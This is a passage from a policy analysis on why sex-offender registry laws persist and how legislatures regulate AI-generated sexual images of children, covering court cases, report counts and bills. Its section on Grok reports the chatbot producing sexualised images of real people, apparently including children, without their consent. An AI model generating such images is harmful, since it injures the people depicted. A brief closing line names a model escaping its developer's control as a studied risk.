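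*Shooting the Messenger* comes closest to testing the taboo on this subject. Its 990 American respondents read testimony that harsher punishment makes offenders more likely to reoffend and that treatment works better. About half read about sex offenders and the rest read about drunk drivers, in otherwise identical wording. When the testimony was about sex offenders, respondents rated the expert's credibility 0.31 standard deviations lower and their belief in the claim was 0.36 standard deviations lower. A police chief lost about as much credibility as a professor did, although respondents trusted the chief more to begin with.

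This looks like a penalty for speaking up, which could discourage officials from reporting unwelcome findings. Respondents may instead have thought that treatment works for drunk drivers but not for sex offenders, and rated the expert lower for being wrong. *Shooting the Messenger* also concludes that the distrust carries over to the expert's later claims on other subjects. That conclusion rests on indirect paths in a statistical model, and the total effect the paper reports on belief in a later claim was indistinguishable from zero.

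One of Campbell and Newheiser's results counts against taboo as the reason people resist evidence. In their first experiment, some participants read about registration and residence restrictions for white-collar criminals instead of sex offenders. As with sex offenders, support fell after participants read the evidence but stayed positive. Since few people regard fraud as unspeakable, taboo may raise initial support more than it changes how people respond to evidence. Harris and Socia's results in *What's in a Name?* (2014) are consistent with this. They showed 498 people policy statements that used the label "sex offender" and 502 people the same statements in neutral language, and the label increased support for the policies.

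Psychologists have also overstated how insensitive people are to consequences when they hold a protected value, one they refuse to trade against others. Earlier studies suggested that such people pay less attention to how many lives or how much forest a choice would save. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* used two ways of measuring preferences. One reproduced the earlier result, but with the other, people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity than people without them.

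Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, point out that most of this research involves low stakes, and that deference to sacred values has to decline as the stakes rise because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every cause. The cost of registries is poorly known. Logan cites a California state board's estimate of $10 billion to $40 billion nationwide, a range too wide to prompt action.

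### Vivid crimes

Kuran and Sunstein proposed the availability cascade in 1999. People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. After a notorious crime, an example comes easily to mind, and each person who voices alarm makes the danger seem more plausible to others. People with doubts keep quiet to protect their reputations, so the agreement looks more complete than it is.

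The history of sex-offender law fits the first half of this account. McLeod (2014), in *Regulating Sexual Harm*, notes that legislators passed almost all of these laws after murders involving kidnapping and rape. Yet strangers commit less than 7 percent of sex crimes against minors, according to the Justice Department figures she cites. The victims Congress named in the Adam Walsh Act were also atypical. Logan counts eighteen, all white and all but one children.

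A cascade explains how a law passes better than it explains why the law is still in force thirty years later, when most voters have forgotten the crime. The second half of the theory, in which doubters stay silent, could explain why the law lasts. Testing this would require comparing what people say in private with what they say in public, which the surveys of support did not do.

### Laws valued as symbols

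Griffin and Miller coined the term "crime control theater" in 2008 to describe AMBER alerts, the emergency broadcasts that American authorities send when a child is abducted. The alerts were popular, but research did not find that they led to more arrests of strangers who had taken children. Krauss and colleagues list four features that scholars now use to identify crime control theater: the law has failed empirically, a moral panic produced it, the public accepts it without question, and it relies on a false story about the crime, such as the belief that strangers commit most child abuse.

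The label's definition includes failure, so anyone who applies it to a law is assuming the law fails, which is what evaluations are supposed to test. Krauss and colleagues apply it to registries partly because of Zgoba and Mitchell's meta-analysis, whose interval ranges from a large benefit to a large harm. Residence restrictions fit the definition better than registries do.

The theory predicts that people will support a symbolic law whether or not they think it works. *The Public's Perception of Crime Control Theater Laws*, a 2021 survey also led by Krauss, partly bears this out. The gap between how much people supported a law and how effective they thought it was was wider for "theater" laws than for five other laws. About 60 percent of respondents rated their support for the sex-offender laws 10 out of 10. But respondents also thought the "theater" laws were more effective than the other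 five. Many supporters may see the law as both a symbol and a safety measure, and the two ratings can't show which matters more to them.

### The risk of voting to relax a rule

A legislator may keep an ineffective law because repealing it is politically risky. Suppose a state removes 1,000 people from its sex-offender registry after five years without an offence. Based on Hanson and colleagues' figures for Michigan, about 20 of them would be convicted of a new sex offence within the next five years, even if the registry makes no difference. Each of those crimes would have a victim, and newspapers could report who voted to remove the offender from the registry. If the registry causes crime by keeping people out of work, nobody can identify which victims would have been safe without it.

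Logan thinks outright abolition would expose legislators to an "intolerable risk" of looking soft on sex offenders. Police officers feel this pressure too. In 2006, when Georgia's sheriffs lobbied to change a rule about living near school bus stops because it was hard to enforce, one of them told a newspaper that anyone who opposed the bill is "seen as soft on crime". Socia found that close party competition predicted which New York counties adopted restrictions, which fits this account.

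Still, fear of voters can't explain every vote. Logan cites a 2013 survey in which 60 percent of legislators thought the laws were effective but could not name any research to support that belief. Those legislators agreed with the voters, so they had no need to fear them. In 2006, Californians passed Jessica's Law themselves in a ballot measure, so no politician's seat depended on the result.

### Most laws last anyway

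All of these explanations assume that these laws last unusually long. To test how long ordinary policies last, the economist Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 that had passed or failed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points in American state referendums since 1900. Luck largely decides votes that close, so if the policies that passed are much more likely to be law decades later, the vote itself is probably the cause.

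A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed. The pattern was similar across subjects, for left-wing and right-wing policies, and in smaller samples of ordinary legislation. Freitas-Groff found little sign that people come to support policies once they are in place. The better explanation was that people stop thinking about an issue after the vote, so nobody puts in the effort to reverse the result.

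Sex-offender statutes usually pass by huge margins, so the close referendums are an imperfect guide to them. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect of winning a vote a century later was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 percent support, because popular policies that lose tend to pass eventually. This suggests that a one-off repeal of a registry law might not last.

The public ignores good news about crime in general, not only on taboo subjects. In six experiments with more than 11,000 people, political scientists corrected false beliefs about crime and saw no change in views on criminal justice policy. *Heavy Hand or a Helping Hand* found that telling people crime was low did not increase their support for social programmes. It describes a ratchet, in which governments adopt punitive policies when crime is high and keep them when it falls.

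A registration law from 1994 that is still in force in 2026 has lasted as most other laws do, so its survival is weak evidence of a taboo. Freitas-Groff found that policies that attract more interest tend to last less well, presumably because someone is always trying to change them. Sex-offender laws look unusual in that public attention has mostly led to additions. If taboo contributes anything, it probably makes changes more likely to expand these laws than to cut them back.

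It is uncertain whether taboo explains why these laws last. The best comparison is with three-strikes sentencing laws, which date from the same years and which several states have since softened. But three-strikes laws had the lowest support of all the "theater" laws in the 2021 survey led by Krauss, so states may have softened them simply because they were less popular.

### Panic or inertia

In *Panicked Legislation* (2022), Carpenter argues that the United States is in a moral panic about sex offenders that, unlike earlier panics, shows no sign of ending. The term comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who used it in 1972 for the exaggerated alarm over youth gangs at the British seaside. Carpenter argues that the panic is sustained by a "mythical narrative" in which strangers are waiting to seize children and nearly everyone who commits a sex offence will commit another. She also draws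 on Sunstein's idea of probability neglect, that people feeling strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is.

Logan admires the article but doubts that "panic" is the right word, because the youths Cohen studied did little damage, whereas sexual offending does a great deal. He also thinks the word poorly describes something that has lasted thirty years. He prefers "stasis", in which early choices make later ones harder to reverse. He cites Lytle's review of state laws, which found that panics might have triggered the original statutes but that later changes were often small adjustments to definitions and procedures. The states also acted at different times and in different ways, which would be odd if one national panic were driving them all.

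The disagreement matters because it points to different remedies. Carpenter wants courts to strike down laws that treat everyone with a conviction as dangerous and give them no chance to prove otherwise. Pennsylvania's courts had seemed open to this argument, but in 2024 the state's Supreme Court upheld the registration law because the challengers had not met their "heavy burden". They had not shown a scientific consensus that sex offenders are no more likely than other groups to commit new sexual crimes. People with sexual convictions do reoffend sexually more often than people released after other crimes, so the challengers were unlikely ever to meet that test. Under such a standard, the existing law also stands whenever the evidence is uncertain.

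Logan has more hope for legislatures, if reformers offer a replacement instead of simply demanding abolition. He recommends a model law approved by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. People would register with the police but not appear on a public website. The law would also cover far fewer offences and cap registration at 15 years. Logan accepts that research alone will not persuade the public, so he wants victims' advocates, fiscal conservatives and police officers to argue for the law together. He also wants legislators to learn that registration and notification do not control crime, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

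### Ontario's plan for a public registry

Canada has had decades to observe public sex-offender registries in the United States. Ontario set up its own registry in 2000 but kept it closed to the public. Police can, however, warn particular people about an imminent threat. In late 2025 the premier, Doug Ford, promised to open part of the registry, and said he would use the notwithstanding clause "in a heartbeat" if the courts found this unconstitutional. That clause of the Canadian constitution lets a legislature override certain rights for five years at a time, after which it must vote again to renew the override.

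*Fear isn't evidence*, an opinion article in the Canadian legal magazine National Magazine, quotes Ford calling the plan "a no-brainer" and saying of offenders, "They make me sick." Ford was saying whose side he was on, and gave no estimate of how many crimes the change would prevent. Tetlock's theory would predict this, since a politician who offered an estimate would invite an argument about whether it was high enough.

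The National Magazine article replies that if public registries made people safer, "the evidence would show it by now". That is too confident, because many of the studies were too small to detect a modest benefit. The article also points out that crime in South Carolina did not fall further once the registry went online, but it leaves out the earlier fall in first-time arrests. Ontario already has a police registry, so the question is what publishing it would add. Some evidence suggests that publication deters some first offences, while other evidence suggests that it somewhat increases reoffending.

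### What has narrowed the rules

Courts have forced several of the changes, including the end of Michigan's school zones. More recently, Logan reports, Michigan's Supreme Court held that the state could not make people register for nonsexual crimes. South Carolina's highest court objected to lifetime registration with no way to earn removal. Colorado's struck down mandatory lifetime registration for people with two or more juvenile adjudications but, like the other courts, left the registry in place.

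Cost and officials' decisions have also influenced these laws. Several states gave up federal money rather than adopt the Adam Walsh standards, and federal health officials loosened their test for the medical use of cannabis.

Some of the families who helped create these laws now want to limit them. The 1994 federal act was named after Patty Wetterling's son Jacob, and she now criticizes how far registration has spread. News coverage of teenagers registered for consensual sex with other teenagers ("Romeo and Juliet" cases) probably helped persuade states to change their rules for that group. Logan notes that these teenagers are only a small part of the registry. He doubts that sympathy could help registrants in general the way the story of Ryan White, a boy who caught HIV from a blood product, helped people with AIDS.

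In many of these cases, reformers argued that the law was never meant for offenders such as a teenage boyfriend or a person whose crime was not sexual. This avoided the taboo trade-off of asking the public to accept more risk from child abusers in return for some other benefit. But narrowing the category does not help the people the law was meant for, including those whose risk has fallen to an ordinary level after many years without an offence.

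### If prevention is not the point

Supporters of these laws could answer that the public may want registration as punishment, or as a way for the state to tell victims that it takes their suffering seriously. If so, a study that finds no fall in recidivism would be irrelevant. *Punishment as Placebo* makes the related argument that the effectiveness of a criminal policy has to be balanced against how the public perceives it.

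Campbell and Newheiser's findings give this reply some support. They asked participants why they favoured the laws, then gave them evidence against those reasons. Support still did not turn into opposition, which suggests that people had other reasons they had not mentioned. But the videos by Krauss and colleagues are evidence against the reply. If people mainly wanted offenders to suffer, a film about how the laws make an offender suffer should not have reduced their support.

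Sex-offender registries offer recognition to very few victims. McLeod cites estimates that of every 100 rapes, victims report between 5 and 20 to the police, and between 0.2 and 5.2 end in a conviction. Only a conviction can put someone on the registry, so most victims never receive whatever acknowledgement it offers. McLeod adds that the registry has not made police more willing to believe victims who come forward. She describes research in which officers were reluctant to take reports and refused to investigate some cases because of the victim's or the suspect's social position.

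A supporter can reply that the law is a statement on behalf of all victims, including those whose attackers were never caught. Recidivism studies cannot refute that argument. It gives the state a reason to condemn sexual abuse publicly, but it does not explain why the state should do so through a searchable map or a 1,000-foot zone around a school.

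## What AI laws on sexual images rest on

Laws on AI-generated sexual images are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Only some of the reasons their supporters give could be tested by a study. The kind of reason a law needs depends mostly on the image. A boy who uses an app to make a nude picture of a girl in his class has harmed her, whatever anyone does after seeing it. A picture of a child who does not exist has no such victim, so the case for banning it has to rest on what its viewers might do, on the trouble it causes the police, or on the view that such pictures are wrong in themselves.

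### Altered, abuse-trained and fully synthetic images

*Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) sorts generated images by their connection to a real child. An altered image is made from an ordinary photograph of an identifiable person. An abuse-trained image comes from a model whose training data included photographs of actual abuse. A fully synthetic image depicts no identifiable person, and in the clearest case the model's training data included no photographs of abuse.

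The evidence of harm is strongest for altered images, because the victims can describe it. In October 2025 a 16-year-old sued the company behind ClothOff, an app that turns photographs of clothed people into nudes. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2026) summarises her complaint. She alleges that classmates used pictures she had posted at 14, and that she cannot find out how far the results have spread. If her allegations are true, the harm does not depend on any theory about viewers. Most federal appeals courts that have considered altered images of children hold that the First Amendment does not protect them, because they damage a real child's reputation, privacy and peace of mind. The Eighth Circuit protects some of these images, but it still upheld a conviction for distributing one.

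For images from models trained on photographs of abuse, Pfefferkorn argues that using a photograph in training harms the child in it again. She also argues that a trade in training data could give people a reason to commit new abuse. This second argument is a prediction, which she presents as something prosecutors might one day be able to show.

Both arguments weaken as abuse photographs become a smaller part of the training data. The link is direct when offenders retrain a model on pictures of a known victim, as some have done. At the other extreme, Stanford researchers reported in 2023 that they had confirmed about 1,000 abuse images in LAION-5B, a public data set of more than five billion images that developers had used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. If one abuse photograph in the training data were enough to make a model's output count as abuse-trained,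 nearly every image from those versions would qualify, including landscapes, so a court would presumably ask for a closer connection.

### Whether fully synthetic images affect offending

People disagree about whether fully synthetic images would increase or reduce harm to children. The images might strengthen a sexual interest in children, make abuse seem normal, or help an offender persuade a child that abuse is normal. They might also satisfy some people who would otherwise look for photographs of real abuse, or for a child to abuse.

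The closest research is on men who collect real abuse photographs. In 2011, Seto, Hanson and Babchishin pooled studies of online sexual offenders. About 12 percent of the men had an official record of an earlier contact (in-person) offence, and in the six studies that asked the men themselves, 55 percent admitted to one. Yet among 2,630 men followed for one and a half to six years, only about 2 percent had a new contact offence on record. Online and contact offenders therefore overlap, but this doesn't establish that the pictures caused the abuse, since a sexual interest in children could lead to both.

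A 2022 survey by Insoll and colleagues questioned people who were searching for CSAM on the dark web, which requires special software to access. Of those who answered, 42 percent said they had tried to contact children online after viewing such material. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figure may not apply to everyone who views this material. Without a comparison group, the survey also can't show that viewing it led them to attempt contact.

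The best-known evidence that sexual images can substitute for abuse comes from the Czech Republic, where pornography became legal after 1989 and possessing child pornography stayed legal until 2007. Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss found in 2011 that reports of child sexual abuse fell over that period. The country was also leaving communism, which changed its police, economy and much of family life, so the before-and-after comparison is very weak evidence that the legal material caused the fall.

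None of this research is about generated images. No published study seems to have followed users of fully synthetic images to measure whether they later abuse children. It is hard to see how anyone could run a good one, because researchers cannot hand out the images at random, and the people they most need to interview would be confessing to a crime. Legislators are therefore guessing when they say that the images lead to abuse, as are critics who say that they prevent it.

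### What the report counts include

Legislators more often quote the number of AI-related reports that NCMEC receives. It received about 4,700 in 2023, or roughly one in every 7,700 of its reports that year. For 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General gives a total of 400,000, of which NCMEC judged more than 182,000 actionable. But NCMEC told Bloomberg in early 2026 that it had received more than a million AI-related reports the year before, so the totals evidently differ in what they include.

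Most of that million came from Amazon, which scanned data it was collecting to train models and found matches with known abuse images. The matches were copies of pictures already in circulation, not images made by AI.

Even a report about a user may not involve an AI image. NCMEC's reports include people asking a chatbot for CSAM, asking where to find it or how to abuse a child, and uploading real abuse photographs as prompts. Google alone reported more than 600 such uploads in 2024. A request can be reported even if the model refused it. Other reports concern finished images, such as altered photographs from children's social media accounts. The number of reports is therefore not a count of images, children or offenders.

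The counts also miss a lot. Anyone can download an image model and run it on a home computer, where no company sees the output. Companies find most CSAM by comparing files with digital fingerprints of known images, and a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file.

The growth is also hard to interpret because companies have become much readier to report. In 2024 Congress widened the list of offences they must report. OpenAI sent about 80 times as many reports in one part of 2025 as in the same part of 2024. Pfefferkorn points out that a platform risks heavy fines for failing to report real CSAM and almost nothing for reporting too much, so it has little reason to work out whether a picture is real. The amount of AI-generated material has surely risen since 2023, but we can't tell how much from the jump from 4,700 reports to 182,000.

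### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress or sexualise people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The group estimated these figures by classifying a sample of 20,000 images and scaling up. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear. The National Association of Attorneys General describes all 23,000 pictures of children as CSAM, but the estimate doesn't support this, because many pictures of a child in a swimsuit would not meet the legal definition. Even if only a small fraction did, a mainstream company's product had made hundreds of illegal images of children, and the people in the photographs had not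 consented to any of the images made of them.

On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI, which makes Grok. They asked it to remove the images, suspend the users responsible, and make sure its new safeguards did more than restrict the feature to paying customers.

A new criminal law, the Take It Down Act, was already in place. President Trump signed it in May 2025 after the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. It makes it a federal crime to share or threaten to share intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. But the removal duty did not begin until May 2026, and the Act defines intimate images by nudity or sexual conduct, so much of what Grok produced fell outside it. The episode is good evidence of a gap in the law on altered images,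 but it has no bearing on fully synthetic ones, although politicians often discuss the two together.

### What American courts allow Congress to ban

Congress first tried to ban fully synthetic images in 1996, when it extended the definition of child pornography to any sexually explicit picture that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that definition in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court had earlier let states ban photographs of abuse because making them requires a crime against a child and circulating them harms the child further, but neither reason applies to a picture made without a real child.

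The government also argued that synthetic images encourage paedophiles to commit abuse, that offenders use them to groom children, that they sustain the market for real CSAM, and that they make cases involving real children harder to prove. The Court rejected all of these arguments. It held that the state may not ban speech merely because it might encourage a crime or because a child might see it. Better studies would probably not have changed the outcome, since the Court objected largely on principle.

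Justice Kennedy wrote that opinion in April 2002. In June, in *McKune v. Lile*, he relied on an unsourced figure when he called the risk of reoffending "frightening and high." The two opinions treat evidence differently mainly because of their legal settings. A government has to justify restricting speech, while courts give prison officials considerable latitude, so a weak claim about sexual danger could fail in the first case and succeed in the second.

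Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which relies on obscenity law instead. A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Constitution does not protect obscenity, whether or not it harms anyone, so section 1466A does not require that the child depicted exist. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit applied it to obscene anime.

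Prosecutors hardly used the section for twenty years. Pfefferkorn searched a legal database in December 2023 and found 138 federal decisions that cited it, compared with 7,475 that cited the main child pornography statute. She suspects that the obscenity test made cases harder to win.

Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, became the test case for AI-generated images. In 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children. Prosecutors say the user was Anderegg and that he had made hundreds of realistic images with Stable Diffusion on his laptop. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and separately with sending obscene material to a minor. They concede that no real child appears in the images.

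In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone for having obscene material at home. The Seventh Circuit upheld his decision on 25 August 2026. The judges considered the government's arguments about grooming, normalising abuse, demand for real CSAM and the difficulty of telling real pictures from generated ones, and found that the Supreme Court had already rejected them in 2002 (Law.co, *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). They expressed "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" but said that only the Supreme Court could redraw them.

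In *United States v. Yener* (January 2026), a Florida judge accepted the reasoning of the trial judge in Anderegg's case but let a possession charge stand, because police had found the defendant's phones in a storage unit and on him at a diner. In the judge's view, the protection applies to the home, and a phone does not count as one. Making the images is still a crime even at home, so the right Anderegg won does little to protect people who make their own.

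These cases show that American law lets the government punish people for making and sharing obscene synthetic images without evidence that the images cause abuse. The part of the law that failed was the ban on keeping such images at home. Punishing private possession requires a further reason, such as protecting actual children, and every reason the government has offered so far is a claim about indirect effects, which needs evidence.

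### New offences in the states

According to the National Association of Attorneys General, at least thirty states had amended their child pornography laws to cover AI-generated images by July 2026. Missouri and Wyoming had banned computer-generated child pornography in 2006 and 2007, long before the current technology existed.

States differ in how realistic an image must be. Alabama and Arkansas require it to be "virtually indistinguishable" from a real minor. California's law covers AI-generated data depicting "what appears to be" a person under 18, which is close to the phrase the Supreme Court struck down in 2002. Prosecutors can probably rely on California's wording only where the image is also obscene or shows a real child.

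Texas has made it a felony to use a picture of a child to train an AI model with the intention of making CSAM, and Wyoming has made it a crime to develop an AI system designed for that purpose. Both laws let police act before anyone has generated an image, which is sensible when someone is training a model on photographs of a particular child. Nobody seems to know how common such training is, and neither state had to establish that before passing its law.

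### The ENFORCE Act

The U.S. Senate's *ENFORCE Act* would require people convicted under section 1466A to register as sex offenders under the Adam Walsh Act, part of the registration system built up since the 1990s. Prosecutors would have no time limit for bringing charges. Judges would have to order supervision after prison, and there would be a presumption against bail for the more serious offences.

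That last provision covers people who make, receive or distribute the images, or who have them with intent to distribute, but not simple possession. The registration provision covers the whole section, including simple possession, and the section applies to drawings and cartoons as well as AI images. Someone whose only offence was having an obscene cartoon on his phone would therefore go on the register if police found him with it outside his home.

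Senator Cornyn, a sponsor of the bill, said that "outdated laws are no excuse for letting vile child abusers off the hook". Some of the people it covers will have abused children, but section 1466A applies equally to those who have not. The bill's sponsors did not estimate how many people fall into each group. The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 16 December 2025. It has no expiry date and does not require a study of its results.

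The House has not voted on the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists it as "held at the desk" since 17 December 2025, which means the House had received it but not sent it to a committee. It was still waiting in August 2026, so the bill is not yet law despite the other chamber's unanimous vote.

A second bill would allow more adjustment of penalties in both directions. The version a Senate committee approved in March 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *James T. Woods Act*, 2026) directs the federal Sentencing Commission to rewrite its guidelines for section 1466A and the main CSAM offences so that they distinguish between offenders by how dangerous and culpable they are. It also repeals three older instructions from Congress that had limited the Commission's choices. But the Commission could not lower the starting point from which judges calculate a CSAM sentence, even if its own data supported doing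 so.

### The bill for an expert commission

In September 2023, 54 attorneys general of states and territories asked Congress to set up an expert commission on AI and child exploitation. Representative Nick Langworthy introduced a bill to create one in 2024. The commission would have investigated how offenders use AI, judged whether existing criminal laws were adequate, and proposed a legal framework. In June 2024, 44 attorneys general endorsed the bill, but it never became law.

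The comparison is weak evidence that Congress prefers punishing this harm to studying it, because only a few in every hundred bills become law, whatever their subject, and the ENFORCE Act has not become law either. The call for study came from the country's chief prosecutors, so it was not a way of putting off punishment. They evidently saw no conflict between abhorring the crime and wanting to know more about it, which counts against a simple version of the taboo theory. Still, no bill since then has revived the idea with similar support, and the states have written their laws without such a study.

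### The British offence of having an image-generator

Unlike American law, British law has never distinguished between real and imaginary children. It was already a crime in England and Wales to make an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child or to possess certain drawn or computer-generated images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence concerning the tools used to make such images.

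It bans making or adapting a "CSA image-generator", and possessing, supplying or offering to supply one. The term means anything "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, including programs, electronic files and online services. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover an ordinary image model, but it does cover a version retrained to produce such images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

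A person has a defence if they were sent the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. The police, the intelligence services and the communications regulator Ofcom have defences for their own work, and the Act deals separately with authorised testing of AI models.

Anyone sentenced to at least twelve months in prison for the offence in England, Wales or Scotland must also join the sex offenders register. In Northern Ireland the threshold is six months. Registration, which British statutes call "notification", means giving details to the police, and the register is not public. Unlike the ENFORCE Act, the British law uses the length of the sentence to limit registration to serious cases.

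Section 72 did not take effect when the Act became law. In late August 2026 the government's legislation website still marked it as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

### Whether these laws have hardened

The table applies the three marks of hardening to the laws above.

| Law | End date or required review | Growth in scope | Kept despite a poor evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1466A (2003) | None | The ENFORCE Act would add registration; a court narrowed the possession offence in 2026 | No known evaluation |
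| Take It Down Act (2025) | None | Too new to judge | No known evaluation |
| State AI laws | Permanent, like most criminal law | From images to training and tools in Texas and Wyoming | No known evaluation |
| UK section 72 (2026) | None in the section | Extends older image offences to tools | Not in force in August 2026 |

The first mark is weak evidence here, because most criminal statutes are permanent and none of these legislatures wrote an end date and then removed it, as Washington did with its residence restriction. The evidence of growth is stronger, although some of that growth follows the technology. When offenders start trading retrained models, a law that covers only pictures is out of date, and extending it is a routine update. Adding sex-offender registration to an obscenity offence is different, because AI does not make registration more effective.

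No law in the table has the third mark, and none could have it yet, because legislators cannot ignore an evaluation that nobody has done. Section 1466A has gone 23 years without one, mostly because prosecutors used it so rarely that there was little to evaluate. At most, one can say that these laws have no built-in way to test whether they work, as was true of the sex-offender laws when they began.

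### AI rules that legislators delayed or cut back

Some of the best-known general AI rules became looser in 2025 and 2026, so a tightening of AI rules across the board doesn't explain the growth of laws on AI sexual images.

The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties in August 2026 on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The same package added a ban on AI systems that make CSAM or intimate images of people without their consent.

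In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to keep AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law before it took effect.

Taboo is one possible explanation, since a politician can say that rules on credit scoring cost too much but can't easily say so about rules on child abuse images. Colorado's law doesn't fit this explanation well, however, because many people also refuse to weigh racial discrimination against money. In experiments on taboo trade-offs by Tetlock and colleagues, many participants were outraged by an insurer who set prices using risk figures that tracked race. The taboo did not save Colorado's law, even though the law was aimed at much the same kind of decision.

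Industry opposition and cost explain the Colorado case better. General AI rules impose paperwork on thousands of lawful businesses, which can hire lobbyists, whereas no trade association represents the people burdened by a ban on making CSAM. The Take It Down Act does require platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images on request, but several of the largest platforms supported it, and most already did this.

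The STOP CSAM Act comes close to a test that separates taboo from cost, because it targets child abuse images and would be expensive for industry. Victims could sue platforms and app stores that recklessly promote or aid child exploitation, and platforms that recklessly host CSAM, for at least $300,000. Technology companies and privacy groups have fought it, largely because they fear it would discourage encryption. Senators first introduced it in 2023, and a committee has approved it unanimously more than once. In June 2026 Senator Grassley was still trying to pass it, this time as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The taboo was strong enough to win unanimous committee votes, but not to get a costly law through Congress in three years. The ENFORCE Act, which costs industry almost nothing, passed the Senate within two months of its introduction.

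One bill is weak evidence, and there are more ordinary differences. The Commission justified its delay partly by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and a criminal ban doesn't need such standards. The Commission also didn't delay every rule, since the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. The most likely explanation is that cost determines whether an AI rule meets organised resistance, and that taboo matters most when there is no such resistance, because then nobody has a reason to ask whether the rule goes too far.

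### Laws that need no proof of later crimes

Supporters of these laws can fairly object to the demand for evidence about offending. A ban on secretly filming people in changing rooms is justified because the filming wrongs the person filmed, whether or not the ban reduces rape, and the same reasoning applies to altered images. The findings in Senator Grassley's amendment, which would also let victims sue over sexual deepfakes, make this argument well. They describe victims who lose control of their likeness and are afraid to go out in public, and say that labelling a picture as fake does not undo the harm. Research could show how common or severe these injuries are, or whether the 48-hour rule gets pictures taken down, but it could not show that making such pictures is acceptable.

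The argument also covers most abuse-trained images, at least where someone has used photographs of a particular child, but it is harder to extend to fully synthetic ones. Obscenity law covers those on the basis of what the Supreme Court once called "the social interest in order and morality", and many people will find it obvious that a realistic picture of a child being raped is wrong whoever drew it. Others think the state should not imprison people over pictures that wrong nobody. A recidivism study would not settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

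Police have a more practical reason for wanting fewer realistic images of any kind. When investigators find a photograph of abuse, they try to identify and reach the child. If thousands of convincing fakes arrive with it, they may spend days looking for a child who does not exist, delaying help for a real one. Pfefferkorn expects this to happen. This concern does not depend on how the images affect viewers, but it is still a claim about an effect, which police forces could easily measure by recording the hours they spend on images that turn out to be synthetic.

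Reasons of this kind can justify a ban, but they do not justify every consequence that legislators attach to it. Congress says it created sex-offender registration to protect the public from people who might offend again. Adding section 1466A to the offences that require registration rests on the assumptions that someone convicted over synthetic images is a danger to children and that registering him reduces the danger. The only evidence on the first assumption is the 2 percent figure for men convicted mostly over photographs of real abuse, and the much higher share who admitted to earlier offences that police had never recorded. The evidence on the second is mixed even for people who have abused a child. The ENFORCE Act would register the people researchers would need to follow, but it does not require anyone to study them.

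## Arguments for legislating before the evidence is in

No legislature that banned AI-generated sexual images had a study of what the ban would do, but that alone doesn't make the bans a mistake. Waiting for studies is also a decision, and people can be hurt in the meantime. Some studies may never happen unless a law requires someone to collect the data. AI researchers have developed these arguments most fully for other risks, such as a powerful general-purpose model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

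### Two versions of the same dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and major laws take years to pass. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition described the first danger more mildly, warning that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". Entrenchment is worse, because a useless rule that legislators can drop causes only a few years of trouble.

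David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they can, industries depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an Edwardian royal commission that thought the worst thing about motor cars was the dust they threw up from the roads.

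Collingridge thought that people who must decide in ignorance should prefer choices whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct, which does not always mean acting early. On that view, when a law is passed matters less than whether people can find out that it is failing and change it. His dilemma concerns technologies that become hard to change, but laws can become hard to change too. A legislature may therefore face the same problem whether it acts early or waits.

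### How a demand for evidence can delay action

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks.

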